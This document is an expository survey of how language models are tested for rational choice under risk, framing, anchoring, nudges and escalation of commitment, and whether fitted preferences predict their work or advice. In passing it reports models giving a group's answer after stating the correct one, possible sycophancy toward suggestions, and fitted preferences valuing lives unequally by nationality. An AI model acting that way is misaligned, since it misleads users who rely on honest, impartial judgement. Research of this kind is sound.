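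- **Continuity.** It chose between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch only once.
- **Independence.** It chose between two options, then chose again after the tester had mixed each with the same third option.

Models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms more often than models that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality.

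Their independence test is much easier than Allais's. In their example, one option pays $30 with 67% probability, the other pays $20 with the same probability, and both otherwise pay $10. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose correctly, including people who show the Allais pattern. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow the instruction and compare the amounts, but reveals little about how it treats certainty.

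Tak and colleagues did not tell the models to maximise money in their later tests of risk attitude. Their main estimates come from one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters). They had it choose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was up to 15% higher or lower. It switched almost completely from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. It valued money roughly in proportion to the amount (an estimated exponent of about 1), weighted probabilities almost as stated, and showed little loss aversion. The gambles in the choice test had probabilities of 30% to 70%, so that test doesn't cover the rare events that matter in insurance.

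Other small models showed similar results. The choices of models that did not reason often barely depended on the difference in average payoff between the options, while reasoning made choices much more sensitive to it.

Ge and colleagues found a similar divide among 20 models of different sizes. They compared each model's choices with those of an agent that always maximises its average payoff. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, though it varied their presentation.

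Comparisons of related open-weight models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference. For gains, the estimated $k$ was 57 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed, in the version trained for mathematics. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect as this training. Most conversational models came closer to maximising the average payoff when they gave a one-sentence reason, but a longer mathematical explanation often reversed some of that improvement.

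The way a prompt conveys probabilities also affects a model's choices. A purchasing model is more likely to be given a supplier's delivery record than a stated chance of late delivery. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced some descriptions with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, but the conversational models did so much less often. Part of this change may be reasonable. A gamble with a 70% chance of winning could win 15 times in 20 trials, and a model given only this record could reasonably estimate the chance at 75%. Many models did better with the longer lists, which fits this explanation, although longer lists may also be easier to interpret.

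Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, often anticipated the choices of language models, including reasoning models. The context of each scenario explained much of the variation in how much risk the models took. Testers should include both bare gambles and realistic stories, because a model may treat a bare gamble as a calculation but weigh other considerations in a realistic story.

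A model that advises people only on the basis of average outcomes may serve a homeowner badly. It would advise her against paying £2,500 to insure a £200,000 house that she has a 1% chance of losing, because the expected loss is only £2,000.

### Unknown probabilities and ownership

Even with reasoning, Tak and colleagues' models departed from standard theory in two other tests. In one, the model chose which of two urns to draw from and won a prize if the ball was red. The first urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Qwen3-4B showed strong ambiguity aversion, and most of the other models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which does not reason, appeared neutral only because it mostly chose based on the order of the options.

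These choices may not reduce the model's expected winnings. If it treats red and black as equally likely in the second urn, both urns give it a 50% chance, and it could pick the known urn just to break the tie. It could also assume that the second urn contains fewer red balls, which the tester can check by repeating the question with a prize for black. To measure the strength of the aversion, she can raise the prize on the second urn. A model that still prefers a known 50% chance of $30 when the second urn pays $40 gives up $5 on average, if it has no reason to expect fewer winning balls there.

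The other test concerned the endowment effect, in which people demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues asked for prices for ordinary objects such as mugs and notebooks. Every model tested showed the reverse, setting lower selling prices than buying prices. Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but pay up to $7.89. A trader who bought from it and sold back to it at those prices would make $2.72 each time.

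Tak and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-4B interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted. To test this, they told it that the object was a gift and that someone else wanted to buy it. The selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when they said the owner wanted to get rid of it. Both were well below the buying price, so this explanation is at best incomplete. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote a "fair" price instead of bargaining for themselves, but did not test this.

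### Reading token scores as utilities

The one-token portfolio choices of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, made without reasoning, allow a more direct reading of preferences. Because a softmax draw is equivalent to a random utility model, the token scores can be read as utilities:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the token's score, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\varepsilon_i$ is the shock. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, so the probability that a shock is below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Token $i$ wins if every other shock $\varepsilon_j$ is less than $\varepsilon_i + (u_i - u_j)/\tau$. Multiplying the probabilities of these events, averaging over $\varepsilon_i$ and substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ gives

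$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{u_j - u_i}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the softmax formula, so the gap between two scores plays the same role as a gap in utility. But the proof holds for any scores, even those of a model with no stable preferences. The scores always produce a ranking within a single prompt, but they reflect a preference between portfolios only if that ranking stays the same across prompts.

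Buchanan and Foster check this with six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1. They corrected the last four for position bias.

| Diagnostic | What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed labels | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 (three models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
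| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 (four models, including GPT-4o) |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a worse third one is added | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

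Every model respected dominance, favouring any portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The transitivity scores are also high. If a model chose its preference in each pair at random, its third preference would agree with the first two half the time, giving a score of 0.5. Some of Claude 4.5 Haiku's apparent cycles may be sampling errors, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate its preferences from 25 queries per comparison, which can easily give the wrong result when a comparison is close.

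These results look better than Tak and colleagues' findings on models without reasoning, partly because the tests differ. Tak and colleagues count a model as incomplete if its answer changes with the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures only whether the answer is a valid label, and the correction removes order effects from their transitivity score. The correction doesn't help a principal who asks a model once, with the options in one order.

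Independence of irrelevant alternatives was the weakest of the diagnostics that correct for position. The score is $2/(1 + e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added to the list. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 4-to-1 preference for one portfolio into a nearly 4-to-1 preference for the other.

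The score also depends on how large a model's score gaps usually are, which makes models hard to compare. Dividing $D$ by the scale factor $\kappa$ converts it into percentage points of expected return. By this rough calculation, the third portfolio shifted Gemma's valuation by 1.8 points of return and Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.2 points. Llama has the best score mainly because its preferences are so weak that even a large shift barely changes its odds.

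### Estimating risk aversion from portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster estimated the risk penalty $\beta$ by fitting this utility function to each model's choices:

$$V = m - \beta(s^2 + m^2)$$

Here $m$ is the expected return and $s$ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. The term in brackets is 125 for a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and 1,369 for one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%.

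| | 5% return, 10% deviation | 12% return, 35% deviation | Favoured portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.004$ | 5 − 0.50 = 4.50 | 12 − 5.48 = 6.52 | Second |
| $\beta = 0.007$ | 5 − 0.88 = 4.12 | 12 − 9.58 = 2.42 | First |

The choice flips at a $\beta$ of 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. The estimated $\beta$ is about 0.004 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and about 0.007 for GPT-4o, so the two OpenAI models would favour different portfolios.

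The formula is only an approximation. It implies that, beyond a certain point, a higher guaranteed return is worse. For Ministral 3 8B, which has the highest $\beta$, that point is a return of about 44%, well above the experiment's maximum of 18%. A tester should not apply the estimates to investments far outside the tested range.

Changing the prompt can also reverse a choice. The compact table that more than halved Ministral's $\beta$ reduced Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.0091 to 0.0002. In the example above, Llama would favour the first portfolio with the standard prompt and the second with the table, so its risk attitude depends on the prompt as well as the model.

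Buchanan and Foster's four small models showed more position bias when they explained their reasoning first, but the effect on risk aversion varied. The estimated $\beta$ fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B but rose in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. All four responded more strongly to differences in value, but none became close to risk neutral. This contrasts with Tak and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since choosing between a gamble and a sure sum involves an obvious calculation, while choosing between portfolios requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. A tester who wants to know how a model will invest should therefore use portfolios as well as simple gambles.

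### Tests of newer models

There is less evidence on the models of late 2026. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, includes choices between gambles and sure amounts. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano, all from families with a reasoning mode, followed average payoffs closely. Each accepted at least 94.3% of the gambles worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10.0% of those worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed average payoffs less closely, accepting 83.5% of the better gambles and 10.8% of the worse ones. GPT-4o mini, an older non-reasoning model, accepted 53.6% of the worse gambles.

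When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same on average, most models usually took the sure amount. This suggests mild risk aversion that affects choices mainly when the averages are close. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent.

Many real decisions don't come with stated probabilities, so a cautious choice may reflect either a dislike of risk or a pessimistic estimate of it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having models rate the danger of a situation before choosing what to do. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on flying a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. For a given level of perceived danger, five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone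 and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 before calculating agreement, which makes the perfect agreement among the other five less impressive.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) comes closest to covering the frontier models of late 2026. It tests nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model makes a series of choices between a safer and a riskier bet. The benchmark measures how much average payoff the model gives up for safety, and divides this risk premium by the spread of the bet so that bets with different stakes are comparable. The risk premium describes a model's attitude to risk, but does not show whether its choices satisfy the independence axiom.

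No Allais test of these newer models appears to have been published. Running one would be cheap, since twenty disguised versions of the two choices, each in both orders and repeated 50 times, would take 4,000 short calls per model. The test should include versions in which both options have the same average payoff. The newer models tend to choose the option with the higher average, so without these versions they could pass without revealing how they treat certainty.

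## Testing for framing, anchoring and other human biases

Psychologists have collected many questions that most people answer irrationally. A tester can ask a model these questions and sort its answers into three classes. An answer is rational if an agent with consistent preferences and correct beliefs would give it, human-like if it matches the mistake most people make, and "other" if it is neither. "Other" answers deserve attention because a principal who is used to human mistakes may not expect them.

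### The same gamble as a gain and as a loss

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of questions that offer the same final amounts in different words:

- You have been given $1,000. Choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

| Question | Final amount from the gamble | Final amount from the sure option |
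|---|---|---|
| Given $1,000, offered a gain | $2,000 or $1,000, equally likely | $1,500 |
| Given $2,000, facing a loss | $2,000 or $1,000, equally likely | $1,500 |

Most people take the sure gain in the first question but gamble in the second. If $W$ is what they already own, the first choice implies

$$u(W + 1500) > 0.5\,u(W + 2000) + 0.5\,u(W + 1000)$$

and the second implies the opposite. No utility function over final wealth allows both. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same options in other words.

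Bini and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately. They counted an answer as rational only if the model took the sure amount both times. They classed a model that gambled both times as "other", although a risk-seeking agent could consistently choose this way. A model that chose at random between the two options on each question would be classed as rational 25% of the time, human-like 25% and "other" 50%.

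### Twelve models of 2022 to 2024

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each question. They chose a large model, a smaller version and a predecessor from each of four families. None was a reasoning model, and the models were asked to give their choice before a short explanation. The table shows how the four large models answered the preference questions. Each cell gives the percentage of rational answers, then the percentage of human-like ones.

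| Human tendency tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk with gains but seeking it with losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Giving losses more weight than gains | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging one decision apart from the rest of one's money | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
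| Preferring known to unknown probabilities | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Being less patient about rewards available now | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

The same models did better on the belief questions, which tested for mistakes such as ignoring base rates or thinking a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

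The large models gave rational answers less often on preference questions, and more often on belief questions, than both their smaller versions and their predecessors. Compared with the smaller versions, the differences were 33 percentage points on preferences and 24 on beliefs. Compared with the predecessors, they were 23 and 41 points. The large models also gave human-like answers on preferences more often than the smaller versions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

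The evidence on preferences is more limited than 100 answers per question suggests. In 18 of the 24 cells in the table, all 100 answers fell into the same class, so the result depends mainly on six questions. For one of these questions, Bini and colleagues counted ambiguity aversion as irrational, which some decision theorists dispute. The comparison by model size is also uncertain, because most of the developers had not published their models' sizes. Bini and colleagues treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it was newer and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

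### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues repeated two further experiments with the six models that could read charts. In the first, a model studied 40 past values of a series and forecast the next ones. The values followed the equation

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, $\mu$ was set to 0, and $\rho$ measures how much of one value carries over to the next. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who predicts 30 is treating $\rho$ as 0.6.

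People tend to overestimate $\rho$, especially when it is low. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) did the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct when they forecast the next value, but overestimated $\rho$ when they forecast five periods ahead. Their forecasts of the next value became less accurate when the prompt described the equation, although this information had made no difference to people.

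In the second experiment, each model viewed price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. The larger models' investments were more positively related to those returns than the smaller models' were, though the difference was not significant for the GPT models. Not all the larger models showed the human pattern, however. Adding up the regression coefficients gives a positive relationship for Claude 3 Opus but slightly negative ones for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

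Bini and colleagues suggest two explanations for the overall pattern, neither of which they tested. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which may teach the models human preferences. More training data and computing power may also help large models learn statistical facts, which would improve their beliefs.

### Adapting the questions for newer models

These results are best read as a record of earlier models. Later reasoning models, such as the Qwen3-4B model that Tak and colleagues studied, often choose between simple gambles by average payoff, though they are still averse to ambiguity. Human-like risk preferences therefore did not simply grow as models improved.

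Kahneman and Tversky's pair of framing problems cannot be used to classify a model that maximises its average payoff. Every option is worth $1,500 on average, so the model has no reason to prefer any of them. It will look perfectly rational if it breaks ties by taking the sure amount, and human-like a quarter of the time if it breaks them at random.

The tester can fix this by changing the sure gain to $450 and the sure loss to $550. Both sure options then leave $1,450, and a model that maximises its average payoff should gamble twice. She can also measure the framing effect directly, as the difference between how often the model takes the sure option in each wording:

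$$F = P(\text{sure} \mid \text{gain}) - P(\text{sure} \mid \text{loss})$$

$F$ should be about zero for a consistent model, whatever its attitude to risk. If the model takes the sure option in 80 of 100 runs with the gain wording and 30 of 100 with the loss wording, $F$ is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses about 0.5 as the typical figure for people.

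### Anchors and the order of evidence

Anchoring occurs when a number or other information that comes first pulls a later judgement towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

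GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always answered Bini and colleagues' anchoring question rationally, while Llama 3 70B never did. Claude 3 Opus gave 43 rational answers and 57 human-like ones. First offers can also act as anchors in price negotiations.

Newer models can still be sensitive to what comes first when they have to find the evidence themselves. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and questions about fictional people and events. The first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Listing the misleading document first increased how often agents adopted the wrong answer by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models.

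When the prompt supplied all the evidence, order had a detectable effect on only one model, Qwen3-Next. The agents that had to search could make only three tool calls and first saw short extracts, so the need to search was not the only difference between the two conditions. Even so, a tester whose model will search for information should not rely on a test that supplies all the evidence at once.

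The agents' records help explain the errors. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 misleading-first trials where it opened the correct document, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it left that document unopened. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it opened the correct document. Getting the agents to read more might therefore help Opus 5, but would probably help MiniMax less.

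Xiao and Yu also tested confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and its searches found contrary evidence 41 points less often. Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

Online shops and booking sites steer customers with nudges, which are changes in presentation that influence a choice without removing any options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared fourteen models with people in a game designed to measure how nudges affect choices.

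The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding up to ten of each kind of prize. The player can see how many points each kind of prize is worth, but not how many of each kind a basket holds. Uncovering one of these numbers usually takes 2 points off the player's score. Suppose one kind of prize is worth 19 points and another 11. A basket with eight of the first and three of the second earns 185 points, or 181 if the player uncovered two numbers before choosing. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average.

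The experiment included three familiar kinds of nudge. The game offered one basket as a default, suggested a random basket before or after the player's first choice, or highlighted one kind of prize by making its numbers cheaper to uncover.

| Nudge | People | Models that followed it significantly more than people |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% accepted it | Seven models, at 94% to 100% |
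| Suggestion before the first choice | 35% accepted it | Eight models |
| Suggestion after the first choice | 25% accepted it | Many models, at 42% to 77% |
| Highlight on a prize that was not the most valuable | 57% looked there first | Eight models, at 83% to 100% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini accepted the default basket every time, while people chose the same basket 51% of the time when no default was offered. The strongest reasoning models (o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. However, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini followed defaults, early suggestions and unhelpful highlights more than people did, even though they are also reasoning models. The results for highlights are harder to interpret because a number that costs less to uncover can be worth uncovering first, even if its prize is not the most valuable one.

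Cherep and colleagues also tested "optimal" nudges, which uncover six numbers at the start for free. Three are random, and a mathematical model of human search picks the other three to be as useful as possible. People earned 163 points when all six were random and 175 with the optimal nudge. GPT-5's score rose from 172 to 180, but GPT-4o mini's stayed between 130 and 138 however useful the numbers were. A model that is easily influenced by nudges can therefore still make poor use of good information.

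More reasoning reduced the effect of defaults. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people did. Compared with minimal reasoning, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much and medium reasoning about 100 times as much.

Reasoning may also make some nudges stronger. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), agents bought groceries from a simulated online shop. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off or set high. High reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. Testing only defaults would have suggested that reasoning protects shopping agents from nudges.

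The basket game is artificial, but agents are also easy to steer on more realistic websites. MIT Media Lab researchers varied prices, ratings and nudges in a web shop across more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models. Nudges and product order strongly affected the agents' choices, while people were far less sensitive to both.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing project because one has already invested in it. A rational agent considers only future costs and benefits. If finishing a project would cost a company £30,000 and bring in £20,000, the company should stop, whether it has spent nothing so far or £100,000.

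Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on one reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They adapted a 1976 experiment in which people invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Playing a finance executive, the model invested $10 million in one of two divisions, learned how the division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

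Working alone, o4-mini did not escalate its commitment to a failing investment. After a failure, it gave the division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After a success, it gave about $14 million in both cases. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and in 99.2% when they were equals. But the published figures are inconsistent. The average share for one division was 0.462 when one copy was in charge and 0.992 when they were equals, which implies an overall average of about 0.73, but the reported overall average is 0.487. Other researchers should repeat this experiment before anyone relies on the numbers.

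In the last set of trials, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. On average, it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues attribute this to the persona's attachment to the division, but the persona also owned stock options tied to it and faced a divorce and college fees. Backing the division could have been in the executive's interest, though not in the company's. The trials included no version without these pressures, so they cannot show which of them mattered.

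A better test changes one thing at a time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) attributes the same past decision either to the model or to someone else, then asks how strongly the model intends to change it. Xiao and Yu made a similar comparison with search agents, giving each a record of ten failed steps or an equally long neutral record. The failed steps reduced the likelihood of switching to a productive strategy by 15 points for Opus 5 and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, but had no effect on MiniMax. Attributing the work to someone else made no detectable difference, so the failed steps themselves seem to have held the affected agents back.

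Models also vary widely in how long they persist with a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did with goals they should have abandoned, while other models persisted far more or far less.

### What a bias score can mislead about

A model may show a bias because it recognises the experiment. Bose tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines matches another after several actors give the same wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, never followed the actors in 120 trials. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model followed them 83.3% of the time. With invented symbols instead of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two non-reasoning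 Llama models hardly ever followed the actors, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

In some trials, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead, so it had evidently not misjudged the lines. It may have recalled the published result, or treated the experiment's name as an instruction to conform. Testers should therefore remove any hint of which bias they are testing, in addition to changing the details to avoid contamination.

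Answers can also depend on what the questioner seems to want. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the nudge study, suggested that models might follow nudges partly because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model might take a suggestion as a request from the user. To check, the tester can state the goal in the prompt, for example that the user wants the most points and has no connection with whoever made the suggestion. If the effect disappears, the original prompt was probably ambiguous. A deployed model may face the same ambiguity, so the tester should report both results.

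Some apparent biases are reasonable uses of information. Bose found that anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities but almost completely determined its estimates of invented ones. If the anchor is the only number in a prompt about a fictional commodity's price, it is the best evidence available. A tester can make an anchor clearly uninformative by saying that it came from a random draw.

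Following a default can be reasonable too. In Cherep and colleagues' game, the default was the basket with the most prizes, which is often a good choice, and accepting it saved the cost of uncovering numbers. People earned 161 points without a default and 175 with one. Nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 with a default, including those that accepted it every time. Random suggestions gave no such advantage. People earned 171 to 174 points with them, but most models earned 137 to 166.

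A model may accept a default because it is the best option or merely because it is the default, and the acceptance rate alone does not show which. The tester should vary the quality of the default and check whether acceptance falls as the default gets worse. For a purchasing model, the default could be the best-value supplier in some trials and an overpriced one in others. If the model accepts 90% of defaults that are overpriced by £50, the expected loss on those orders is £45 each. If it accepts only good defaults, a high acceptance rate is not a concern.

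## Checking whether measured beliefs and preferences predict other behaviour

A model that answers test questions consistently may still behave differently when deployed. A purchasing model might rank suppliers consistently in a test but place its orders by some other rule, or handle contracts less carefully for the suppliers it ranks low. To check for this, a tester measures a preference or belief in one setting, uses it to predict behaviour in another, and compares the prediction with what the model does.

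### Fitting a utility ranking to choices

The tester first asks the model which of two outcomes it prefers, then repeats this for many pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models this way on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only A or B, so they did not write out any reasoning.

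The next step is to find the utilities that best explain the answers. Mazeika and colleagues used a model based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from answer to answer around a mean $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on $d$, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utility:

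$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}, \qquad P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d)$$

$\Phi(d)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $d$. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0.4 and −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. The tester can make the second prediction without asking the model about that pair. She therefore fits the utilities to some of the pairs and checks how often they predict the model's choices on the rest. If the model chose at random, about half of these predictions would be correct.

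Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models' preferences were cyclic in under 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some fitted preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

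These results suggested that models might be developing goals their developers had not intended. But even the open-ended questions were about what the models would choose, so the answers did not show whether the preferences affect other kinds of work.

### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do better work when it leads to an outcome they rank highly. The researchers first fitted preference rankings for each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, covering religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, most preferences were sensible, such as saving elephants over cockroaches, but the models also valued people from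 sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

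The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of untied comparisons, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better entries and that the judges would notice the improvement.

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
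| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No stated cause | 40.5% |

The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect the improvement. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason on the essay task, which made no difference either.

The experiment shows that a model's ranking of outcomes can predict its choices very well without predicting the quality of its work. Outcomes may still affect that quality, since even the low-ranked outcome saved lives in three of the four areas, and the models did produce worse work for harmful causes. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes without using the models' rankings, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. They did not test the most advanced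 models.

Preferences may influence advice more than they influence work quality. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 potential donation recipients with minimal reasoning. In separate sessions, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low.

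The effects on performance were much weaker. When correct answers to reading questions earned money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on performance in longer agentic tasks.

The advice question closely resembled the preference question, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Both may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. Even so, a model's ranking of charities affects a client who asks where to give £10,000, whether or not it affects how well the model writes essays.

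Preferences measured with simple questions may also fail to predict behaviour when several aims conflict. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. A model may contribute because it values the other players' gains, or because it expects them to contribute in return. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied this game and two others about cooperation. It estimated the models' preferences together with limits on their decision-making, such as planning only one step ahead. Preferences from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

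Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a choice between two options does not isolate a model's genuine preferences, so the gap between what a model endorses and what it chooses depends partly on how the tester asks. A tester should therefore measure preferences in tasks that resemble the job, such as placing orders, and test the predictions on new examples of the same job.

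### One ranking or several

A single ranking may not describe a model's choices, even within the same kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score counts only which option a model is more likely to choose in each pair, not how much more likely. Stricter tests use the choice probabilities.

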